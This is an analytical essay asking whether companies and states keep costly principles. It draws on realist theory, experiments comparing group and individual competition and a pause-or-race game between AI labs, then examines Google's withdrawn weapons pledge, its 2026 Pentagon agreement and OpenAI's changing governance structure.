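In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued that individuals can sometimes put other people's interests before their own, but that nations are more selfish and much less able to criticize themselves. He thought citizens' unselfishness could even make a nation worse. When a soldier gives his life for his country, the country may use his sacrifice for selfish ends. Hans Morgenthau, in *Politics Among Nations* (1948), traced politics to a desire for power in human nature and held that statesmen pursue interest, which he defined in terms of power.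 He argued that a private person may accept ruin for a principle, but a leader has no right to ruin a nation for one. Like Friedman's argument about executives, this is a moral case for serving the interests of the people one represents.

Kenneth Waltz explained why states put their own security first without assuming that human nature is selfish. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959) he borrowed Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, which will feed only himself. Even a hunter who would prefer a share of the stag has reason to leave if he suspects that another will. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979) Waltz compared states to firms in a market. No world government will rescue a state that comes under attack, so each must look after its own security, and those that fail suffer for it. Even a well-meaning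 government would have to arm itself if it couldn't be sure of its neighbours.

States that are mainly selfish will treat a treaty as something to exploit, but if states are mainly afraid, inspections that show what rivals are doing should change how they behave. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a class of missiles and to admit each other's inspectors. That fits the argument from fear well, though each government also had selfish reasons to want the other's missiles gone. Wendt pointed out in the 1990s that the lack of a common authority does not determine how frightened states will be. American officials worry far less about hundreds of British nuclear weapons than about a handful of North Korean ones. What states believe about one another therefore matters even on Waltz's account.

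### Experiments on groups and individuals

*Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) cites Niebuhr's view that groups are more arrogant and hypocritical than individuals, and more ruthless in getting what they want. Psychologists have tested part of this claim, mostly by comparing prisoner's dilemma games between two individuals with games between two groups. In the game, each side chooses to cooperate or compete. A side earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but if both compete, each earns less than if both had cooperated.

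*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons from games of this general kind and found that groups were usually more competitive than individuals. The difference was larger when group members had to reach a joint decision, when participants could talk freely and when their interests conflicted severely, as they often do when two boards negotiate. It was smaller when the experimenter made the opponent answer each move in kind, which suggests that groups behave better when they expect retaliation.

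The 2015 experiment shows one way this difference can arise. Women studying at the University of Southampton each sat in a cubicle, talked by video for a minute with a person on the other side of the room, and then chose once whether to cooperate or compete. Some played for themselves, while others belonged to three-person teams that expected to share their winnings equally. The experimenters told some participants in each condition that they would later discuss their choice with the two people on their own side. Among those who expected this discussion, 50 percent of team members competed, compared with 14 percent of individuals. When choices were private, the figures were 26 and 17 percent, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

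Across both conditions, whether people played for a team or for themselves accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in their choices that other factors did not explain (a partial eta squared of 0.08), which psychologists would usually call a medium-sized effect. The paper reports 236 participants, but its statistics imply 137 pairs, or 274 people, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. People competed most when they had to answer to their own side, which fits Friedman's picture of the executive as an agent, though even then half of their choices were cooperative.

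Other experiments make Niebuhr's claim look too simple. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* reports the most competition when groups faced groups, but no significant difference between groups facing an individual and individuals facing a group. So some of the competition comes from how people treat groups. Gong, Baron and Kunreuther, in *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found that groups cooperated less than individuals when the payoffs were certain, but more when chance affected the payoffs. They suggest that a wish to avoid guilt and blame was part of the reason. This exception may be relevant to AI development, because its results are highly uncertain.

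Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, tested 398 students and found that groups were more competitive than individuals, whether or not the players had equal power. When power was unequal, the stronger player was more competitive than the weaker one. Wildschut and Insko distinguish competing out of fear that the other player will compete from competing out of greed, to take advantage of the other's cooperation. All these experiments used small stakes and temporary groups, so they are weak evidence of how often a company or government would compete. But the distinction also applies to firms deciding whether to pause AI development, which may continue because they fear their rivals will or because they want to get ahead while their rivals pause.

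### Two firms that would both rather pause

Suppose firms A and B must each decide whether to pause work on a dangerous new model or race to finish it, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and each number reflects everything the firm cares about, including the danger to itself.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
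| A races | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Suppose two firms, A and B, must each choose whether to pause or race. Each gets 10 if both pause and 4 if both race. If only one pauses, it loses its market and gets nothing, while the other gets 8. If A thinks B is equally likely to pause or race, pausing is worth 5 to A on average and racing is worth 6, so A races. If B reasons the same way, it races too. A will pause only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to pause. Neither firm is greedy in this example, since each would rather pause if the other does.

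Verification can change the result. Suppose inspectors would soon tell A if B was racing, so that A could restart before falling far behind, and that this raised the value of pausing alone from 0 to 3. A would then pause if it thought there was more than a one in three chance that B would pause. Two firms that each saw a 50% chance of the other pausing would now both pause.

Greed makes the problem harder. If racing alone yields 12 instead of 8, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by racing whatever the other does. Raising the payoff for pausing alone from 0 to 3 does not help, because racing still yields more whether the other firm pauses (12 against 10) or races (4 against 3). Verification would work only if the other firm could respond fast enough to cancel most of the cheat's gain. A penalty of 3 for racing directly cuts the payoff from racing alone to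 9, so neither firm gains by cheating a partner it trusts to pause. But a firm that fears its rival will race still prefers racing, which now yields 1, to pausing alone for 0. With a penalty of 5, each firm does better by pausing whatever the other does.

A large lead removes the leading firm's fear. In the original table, if A is so far ahead that pausing alone is worth 6 to it, A will pause whatever B does, and B, knowing this, will pause too. But if racing alone is worth 12 to B, B will race to catch up while A pauses, and the lead will shrink. A real leader may also choose to press its advantage, as the stronger players did in Wildschut and Insko's experiment.

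Extra rivals make pausing riskier. Suppose a firm is 80 percent confident that any one rival will pause, which is enough in the original example. With two such rivals, its confidence that both will pause is only 64 percent, just under the two-thirds it needs. This assumes that the rivals decide independently and that one racer can do as much damage as two. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) found that cooperation in repeated games also fell as the number of players rose, even with the main payoffs held constant. They attribute this to greater uncertainty about what the others would do.

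Racing is therefore poor evidence that a firm is greedy. Supporting a binding pause doesn't prove that a firm isn't greedy either, because even the greedy firms in this example would rather both pause than both race. A firm's behavior after learning that its rivals had really stopped would be more revealing.

### A version of the view that could be wrong

The interest-and-power view is easy to defend against contrary evidence. If a company keeps an expensive promise, a believer can say it did so to improve its reputation or retain its engineers, and if it breaks the promise, that it did so to save money. If reputation and morale count as interests however small or doubtful their value, the view is compatible with any behaviour and therefore predicts nothing.

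In *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*, a February 2026 opinion article in RealClearMarkets, Ivan Sascha Sheehan suggests that Anthropic's support for regulation serves its own interest, because the cost of complying would keep smaller competitors out. That may be so, but if Anthropic had opposed regulation, a critic could as easily have said that it was avoiding that cost. Sheehan asks only for scrutiny, which is reasonable, but scrutiny requires some way to tell whether self-interest explains the company's position.

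Friedman offers a better starting point because he named gains that someone could check. He thought that companies often use social responsibility as a "cloak" for self-interest. A large employer in a small town, for example, might improve the town to attract good workers or reduce theft. If the expected gains were much smaller than the cost, self-interest would be a weak explanation.

To be testable, the argument needs a definition of interest that is fixed before anyone looks at the outcome. A firm's interests might be revenue, market position and legal safety over the next three years, and a state's might be wealth, military strength and security from attack. Reputation and morale would count only if evidence from the time showed how they were likely to affect these interests. The claim is then that firms and states will usually drop, narrow or reinterpret a stated principle when keeping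 it would clearly do their interests more harm than good.

The rival commitment view is that some institutions follow some principles for their own sake and will accept a net loss to keep them. This view allows that an institution may give up a principle if the loss is large enough.

| Evidence from a costly test | Interest-and-power view predicts | Commitment view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A large net loss, foreseen at the time | The institution drops or narrows the principle | It keeps the principle, at least up to a substantial loss |
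| Timing of any change | The change follows a new customer, rival or threat | The change follows new facts or arguments about the principle itself |
| Several firms facing similar costs | They make similar choices, whatever they have declared | Firms with different commitments make different choices |
| Decisions that outsiders are unlikely to discover | The institution keeps the principle less strictly than in public | It keeps the principle about as strictly |
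| A form of words that would permit the disputed conduct | The institution accepts it | It refuses, or insists on limits that work |
| Conduct after breaking the principle | It stays silent or changes the wording | It admits the breach and tries to repair it |

This evidence varies in strength. An institution loses little by apologizing, so admitting a breach is weak evidence unless it also pays for repairs. Two firms that seem to have the same amount to lose may not, because one has more cash or staff who are readier to leave. Timing can also mislead, since a new contract may prompt directors to think hard about an old principle for the first time. Secret decisions would be the best evidence, but few of them become public.

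A single refusal that hurt the institution making it would not refute a claim about what institutions usually do, but a run of them would. In each case, defenders of the interest-and-power view should be able to identify gains the institution could reasonably have expected when it decided. For example, someone who explains Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms by interest needs to identify expected gains about as large as the losses it risked, which takes more than showing that some customers admired it.

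### Mixed motives

These tests could be unfair to institutions if they required purer motives than people have. Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business, and he denied that this honesty had moral worth. But many honest shopkeepers also think that cheating is wrong, and few could say how much each reason contributes. People ordinarily call someone decent without first establishing that she gains nothing from acting well.

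We can test whether a moral reason mattered by asking whether the company would have acted differently without it. Suppose keeping a promise will cost a company $100 million and bring it $80 million through recruitment and goodwill. On interest alone, it would break the promise. If its directors will give up as much as $30 million for the principle, they will keep it. The principle changes the decision even though self-interest covers most of the cost, so evidence of the $80 million benefit does not show that the principle was a sham.

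In this example the company would break its promise if the cost rose above $110 million. Defenders of the interest-and-power view can fairly say that a principle the company would abandon at some cost is weak protection against a customer as rich as a government. Most people would also abandon their principles if the sacrifice were large enough, but a person who will make a sacrifice for a principle usually remains willing to do so after changing jobs. A company may lose that willingness when a few directors leave or new investors arrive, even if its published principle stays the same.

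## Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons

Google changed both its published principle and its conduct. In June 2018 it published a pledge not to build AI for weapons. It deleted the pledge in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models for classified work.

### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage with AI, and Google supplied some of the technology. An engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew colleagues' attention to it in an internal blog post, according to the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group. Many engineers feared that the military would use the software to single out people to kill. In April 2018 staff petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the work. AI Business (2018) reported over 3,000 signatures and The Week's *Project Maven* more than 4,000.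 The petitioners made a business argument as well as a moral one, warning that Maven would damage Google's brand and "its ability to compete for talent". About a dozen employees then resigned, according to The Week, though Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported dozens.

Google decided to let the contract lapse. According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, the contract was worth only a few million dollars, and Palantir took over the work. Google therefore gave up little money and probably kept engineers it wanted, so the decision is weak evidence of a moral motive. Days later, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, Google published its pledge, which could have cost it more because it covered future contracts of any size.

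Google called its new AI Principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. It said it would not design or deploy weapons "or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". It would go ahead with other work that carried a material risk of harm if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, but the ban on weapons had no such exception.

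The pledge allowed many kinds of military work. Google said it would continue to help armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In judging whether a technology might be misused, it would also consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom one. The pledge clearly ruled out a system built to aim missiles. A general-purpose model that could draft both supply orders and target lists was a harder case, since injuring people is not its principal purpose. This difficulty was less obvious in 2018, when Google had no product like Gemini.

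The pledge seems to have had some effect. Alex Turner, a research scientist who later resigned from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, credits it for Google's decision in 2018 to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. Outsiders do not know how likely Google was to win, so they cannot tell how much it gave up. By December 2022 it had won a share of a separate $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of the laboratory, signed a letter arguing that Google's military contracts already violated the principles. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reported that they cited Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google took no decisive action in response.

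### The revision of February 2025

Google announced the change in *Responsible AI*, a blog post that also covered its annual safety report. Under the heading "Updating AI Principles", Google introduced three broad tenets about innovation, responsible development and collaboration. The post did not mention that Google had dropped its list of applications it would not pursue, so readers had to compare the old and new principles to find out. Google still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It would now judge every project, including weapons, by whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

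Google said it revised the principles because AI had grown from a research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and because there was now "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". It also said that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security.

The second reason is serious. If authoritarian states will build AI weapons whatever Google does, its refusal will not stop them and may leave democracies less able to defend themselves. Someone could sincerely come to believe this after years of thinking the opposite. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and co-wrote the post, has since said that democratic values can no longer be taken for granted.

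But the case for helping democracies defend themselves does not by itself justify dropping limits on how they use the help, since an elected government can also use AI to watch its own citizens. Google also did not explain how its own participation would affect the competition it described. Ten days after the post appeared, Axios (2025) published an interview in which Hassabis warned that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. A person can regret a race and still want the better side to win, but that side may make the race more dangerous by speeding up.

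### What is known of the 2026 agreement

By March 2026 Google was supplying Gemini to the Pentagon's workforce of three million for unclassified tasks. On 27 April hundreds of employees published a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified work. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They argued that Google would not be able to see how the military used its models on classified networks, so it could be sure of avoiding harm only by refusing the work.

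Within about a day, the technology news site The Information reported that Google had signed the deal. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* pointed out that the terms came from a single anonymous source and that Google had not yet confirmed anything. Google's public sector division then confirmed the agreement and, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, described it as an extension of a November contract. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a source who said the agreement allowed "all lawful use". The full contract is classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

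| Term or fact | Where it comes from | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Google supplies AI for classified networks | Google's public sector division; the department's announcement of 1 May | Confirmed by both sides |
| Use for "any lawful government purpose" | The Information's source; a second source for Axios | Press report, though the department also announced "lawful operational use" |
| The system "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight | The Information's source | Press report; Google has publicly endorsed the same limits |
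| Google has no right to control or veto lawful government decisions | The Information's source | Press report |
| Google must help adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks | The Information's source | Press report |

If the reported wording is accurate, the limits on surveillance and weapons have little legal force. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that "should not be used for" indicates that a use is unwelcome but does not make it a breach of contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, said that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require human involvement between choosing a target and firing on it.

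A supplier might try to enforce a weak clause technically, for example by training its model to refuse certain requests. Google's duty to adjust the filters would remove much of that protection. Google also could not easily detect misuse, because classified networks are cut off from its own systems. The law would still bind the military, but Google itself would have almost no way to hold the military to the stated limits.

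Bullock and others think these terms are weaker than OpenAI's, because OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safety software. But Bullock cautions that OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses may undercut the published ones (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). There is also no public evidence that Gemini has chosen targets (IBTimes UK, *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*).

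### Why the staff had less influence

The 2018 petition gathered about 4,000 signatures, and the April 2026 letter had more than 600 when news of the deal broke. This gap overstates the fall in opposition. Google signed the deal within about a day of the letter's publication, and the letter had around a thousand signatures by early May. Earlier in the year, more than 900 employees had publicly backed Anthropic's limits on military use. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the April letter, but a third of all signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

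In the Fortune article, Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, blames changes in the labour market and in management. Technology firms have cut staff, and she thinks they hope AI will replace some of their engineers, so a threat to resign carries less weight. She also says that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organize. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, from HR NEWS, recounts that in 2024 Google fired employees who had protested against Project Nimbus. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon agreement because management had never clearly announced it. A memo to staff said that Google "proudly" worked with the military but did not acknowledge the contract.

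Refusing had become riskier too. In 2018 Google could drop a small contract without being punished. By April 2026 the government had tried to shut Anthropic out of defence work for refusing similar terms, while OpenAI and xAI had accepted them. The Pentagon also needed any one supplier less. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told reporters that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. Under these conditions, even 4,000 signatures might not have made Google refuse, so the different outcome alone does not show how much power the staff had lost.

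Protest continued after the signing. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, announced his resignation in June. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reports that he called the decision "unavoidable". In October Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, resigned because he thought Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified use. Sofia Liguori, who had worked at DeepMind on routing power through electrical grids, left the same month over its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the agreement became public. Google responded to the October resignations by saying that it reviews government contracts through a consistent process, has safe channels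 for complaints and forbids retaliation. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) shows the dispute continuing in late October, almost six months after the department's announcement.

### One insider's account

Turner's account is the most detailed from inside the company. He worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June and published his reasons in July, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. He says he first campaigned against Google's sales to American immigration agencies, then turned to the Pentagon negotiations in February.

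He judged that Google could easily replace a hundred engineers but not a handful of its leading researchers, so he focused on Jeff Dean, its chief scientist. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed their limits. Dean did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times, as quoted by Turner, reported that the brief and the memory of 2018 made some Pentagon officials wary of relying on Google. So dissent could still affect Google's business, even if it did not stop the agreement.

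Turner also wrote a 25-page alternative to "all lawful use". Under it, Google would have required appropriate human control over each use of force and barred the military from using its AI to profile people in bulk. A panel of senior staff would have reviewed contracts, and if executives overruled the panel, employees would have learned of it in a yearly report. Turner says that Hassabis referred the plan to two policy officials, who did not give him their opinion before Google signed. Google could have offered these terms, but the Pentagon might well have rejected them, as it had rejected Anthropic's.

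Turner says senior managers had repeatedly assured him that Google would not sign such an agreement. If he is right, they may have misled him, or the leadership may have changed its mind. The managers may also have believed what they said, in which case even senior people at Google could not predict how the company would act on its principles.

Turner's testimony has limits. He was a campaigner who lost, and he does not quote private conversations without permission, so readers cannot check much of what he says about other people. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign from the fact that the contract has no binding limits, but Dean could have pressed hard in private and failed. Turner is more reliable on his own actions and the replies he received. He also reports evidence that favours Google, including its withdrawal from a contest to build software for military drones.

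### The drone contest

In early 2026 Google was among the successful entrants in a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. On 11 February it told the government it was withdrawing. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but according to The Next Web, Bloomberg saw records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The withdrawal became public only in April, on the same day Google confirmed the Gemini agreement.

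The withdrawal is some of the best evidence that Google still had a principle about weapons. Google had already deleted the pledge, so it was under no public obligation to withdraw. It also gave an excuse that hid the ethical reason, so it can hardly have expected public praise. The most likely benefit to its reputation was avoiding another staff revolt, and that may have been part of what the reviewers considered. But withdrawing cost Google little. It gave up only a chance at prize money, and its cloud business had a $240 billion backlog of orders. The episode suggests that an ethical objection can stop a project at Google when little money is at stake.

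The two decisions of 2026 fit a distinction between building a weapon and selling a general tool that someone may use in one. Google mentioned the difference between custom and general-purpose work in 2018 and again in 2025, so it did not invent the distinction to excuse the Gemini agreement. An engineer who tunes software to steer armed drones knows what it is for, while the maker of a general model usually does not. But the military could use Gemini on a classified network to help plan the same kind of operation without telling Google. Turner points out that Google's revised principles require it to weigh the benefits of a use against its harms, which it cannot do without knowing what the use is.

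### Whether Google broke its word

Google withdrew its 2018 pledge fourteen months before the Gemini agreement, so the agreement did not break it. Even if the pledge had still been in force, the agreement might not have broken it, because the wording applied only loosely to general-purpose tools. The withdrawal itself is open to stronger criticism.

In Pettit's terms, much depends on whether Google had made a promise or only declared an intention. The pledge's text supports both readings. "We will not design or deploy" sounds like a promise, and employees who stayed or joined because of it had reason to rely on it. But Google also said in the same document that it was willing "to adapt our approach as we learn over time". On that wording, Google had reserved the right to revise the principles, so revising them was not in itself a breach.

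Even if Google had a right to change its mind, it had a duty to be open about doing so. It published the revision and gave general reasons, which is better than breaking a rule in secret. But it never said that it was lifting its ban on weapons or explained why that ban had become wrong. Hassabis later told an interviewer that nothing had changed about the principles, because they had always been about weighing benefits against risks. But the weapons clause did not call for such weighing. Google did not need to deny the change if it had good reasons for it.

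Google seems to have treated the pledge as a principle to follow when the sacrifice was limited. Some critics would conclude, more harshly, that the pledge never bound Google at all, but the abandoned bid of 2018 counts against them if Turner is right about the reason for it. The drone contest also suggests that Google's scruple outlasted the written pledge. The record fits the interest-and-power view too, because Google gave a rivalry as its reason for the change and later accepted wide terms from a powerful customer. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google's leaders changed their minds about military AI or found a respectable reason for what they already wanted to do.

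In a related 2018 pledge, DeepMind as an organization, and Hassabis and Dean as individuals, promised not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. According to Turner, the pledge was never formally withdrawn. He thinks signatories who stayed at Google should explain how the new agreement is consistent with the pledge, renounce the pledge, or leave. They could answer that supplying a general model is not the same as supporting a weapon, but Google has reportedly given up any power to veto such a use, so keeping their promise would depend on the Pentagon's restraint.

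DeepMind workers who sought union recognition in May asked Google to restore the ban on weapons and surveillance tools. According to Paul (2026), in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, they also wanted an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. If Google only restored the ban, management could remove it again. An independent body could at least object before that happened, and employees with a right to refuse could withhold their own work even if management did remove the ban.

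## OpenAI's promise to put its mission before profit

OpenAI's founders tried to make their promise harder to withdraw than Google's weapons pledge, which Google could drop by editing a web page. They built the promise into the organization's legal structure. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit that would develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors would not have to protect anyone's profits. Over the next four years OpenAI added a charter, and then a company that could take investors' money but had to answer to the nonprofit's board.

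### The original safeguards

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 sets out how OpenAI will ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI declares in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests before one's own, and directors normally owe it to a company and its owners. Humanity cannot sue to enforce this duty, but OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

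The Charter also makes the unusual promise that OpenAI will stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. The clause would take one firm out of a dangerous race, but OpenAI decides for itself which rivals share its values, and it can easily find reasons to distrust a competitor.

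By 2019 OpenAI wanted billions of dollars for computing power, so it created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their stake, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Later investors negotiated their own caps. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that Altman said in 2021 that the cap had fallen to single digits. Returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI later explained that the cap protected it from its own incentives, since a company that could "capture value without bound" might risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

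Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would not license technology to Microsoft if doing so went against the mission. Under another clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026).

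The nonprofit's board could also dismiss the chief executive. These rules gave the board legal authority, but the company still depended on other people for its money, computers and research.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. If the complaint was true, this was a reasonable use of its power, because directors cannot judge whether a company is serving its mission when its chief executive misleads them. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had spent months gathering evidence of what he called a pattern of deception, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Within five days of the dismissal, Altman had returned and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

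The staff had the most immediate leverage. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had changed his mind, was among them. Many were loyal to Altman or angry that the board would not explain itself. They were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. That gave them a financial reason to want Altman back, as O'Mara's account of stock awards would suggest.

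Microsoft had no seat on the board and could not overrule it. But it supplied OpenAI's computers and much of its money. It also offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, which made the staff's threat to leave believable. Other investors had no vote either, but they wanted Altman back and controlled money OpenAI would soon need.

The directors could lawfully have refused to give way. They might then have controlled a company with hardly any staff, while the same researchers continued their work at Microsoft, which had no charter putting humanity first. Even a board that cared only about the mission could have concluded that holding out would harm it. The law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) conclude in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that commercial interests prevailed. That is largely right, though the board also weakened its own position by giving the staff almost no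 evidence for its decision. A fuller explanation might have kept some of them on its side.

The episode is also hard to reconcile with French's account of corporate decisions. By OpenAI's official rules, the board's vote to dismiss Sam Altman was OpenAI's decision, yet nearly everyone who worked there rejected it and reversed it within a week. That gives future directors reason to hesitate before a similar vote. In the Bloomberg opinion article *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) thought another such dismissal was unlikely and that the new board was pressing harder for returns to investors.

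### The restructuring of 2025

In December OpenAI (2024) proposed that a public benefit corporation should "run and control" its business and that the nonprofit should pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. This plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, objected in talks with OpenAI. In May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring on those terms on 28 October 2025.

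The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, and Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the Foundation would spend an initial $25 billion on health and on protection against AI's risks. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove every director, and it would keep that power even if it owned less of the company.

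| | Capped-profit company, 2019 | OpenAI Group, from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | No cap |
| The nonprofit's financial share | Everything above the caps | 26 percent at closing, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |
| Priority of the mission | The Charter always comes first | Only the mission counts on safety and security; on other matters directors also weigh shareholders' interests |
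| Outside oversight | States' general powers over charities | The same powers, plus conditions that OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general |

The change in the nonprofit's share matters most if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders imagined, because the nonprofit gave up most of that possible gain for a more dependable return. Suppose, using invented figures, that investors' returns were capped at a total of $1 trillion and paid first. If the company returned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old arrangement, but its 26 percent stake would now give it $2.6 trillion, before any extra shares or dilution. If the company returned only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old arrangement and would now receive $260 billion.

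The mission's priority also became narrower. In 2019 it applied to everything the company did. Now it is absolute only on safety and security questions, and somebody has to decide which questions qualify. Releasing an untested model clearly does, unlike setting a subscription price, but the company's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon could be classified either way.

The conditions are strong within that narrower area. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, though he may attend its meetings. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees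 to change the company's mission or give up its right to appoint directors. A San Francisco court would settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

These terms answer some of the usual criticisms of public benefit corporations. A few months earlier, in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* (2025), the management professor Christopher Marquis had complained that Delaware law requires no measurable goals and lets such companies keep their progress reports private. He also noted that only shareholders can sue, although most people harmed by an AI system are not shareholders. California now requires annual public reports and regular meetings with its officials. It did not require measurable goals, and it gets notice of changes but cannot veto them, so an attorney general who wanted to stop one might still have to go to court.

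The same people run both bodies, a weakness that the conditions leave largely in place. At the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI promised only to move one more off it within a year. For the Foundation to overrule the company's board, seven people would have had to overrule themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The dismissal of 2023 was an attempt to do so, but it failed, which supports his larger point.

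OpenAI's mission statement has become weaker on safety while its legal duties on safety have become stronger. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company removed the word "safely". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) reports that the 2024 version cut several sentences down to one, about AGI benefiting all of humanity. Critics took the removal of "safely" as a sign of the company's priorities, but it probably matters less than the signed conditions, which a court could enforce whatever the mission statement says.

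### Whether the mission needed the money

OpenAI's main defence is that a charity could not have paid for AGI. Its early backers pledged $1 billion, but it reports raising only $137 million in cash donations. By 2019 it thought it would need about $10 billion, more than seventy times what it had raised in donations, and by 2025 Altman was writing of hundreds of billions. Its lawyers repeated the argument in court in 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. Donors would probably not have given a research charity such sums, so OpenAI had a good reason to take investment if it meant to build AGI itself.

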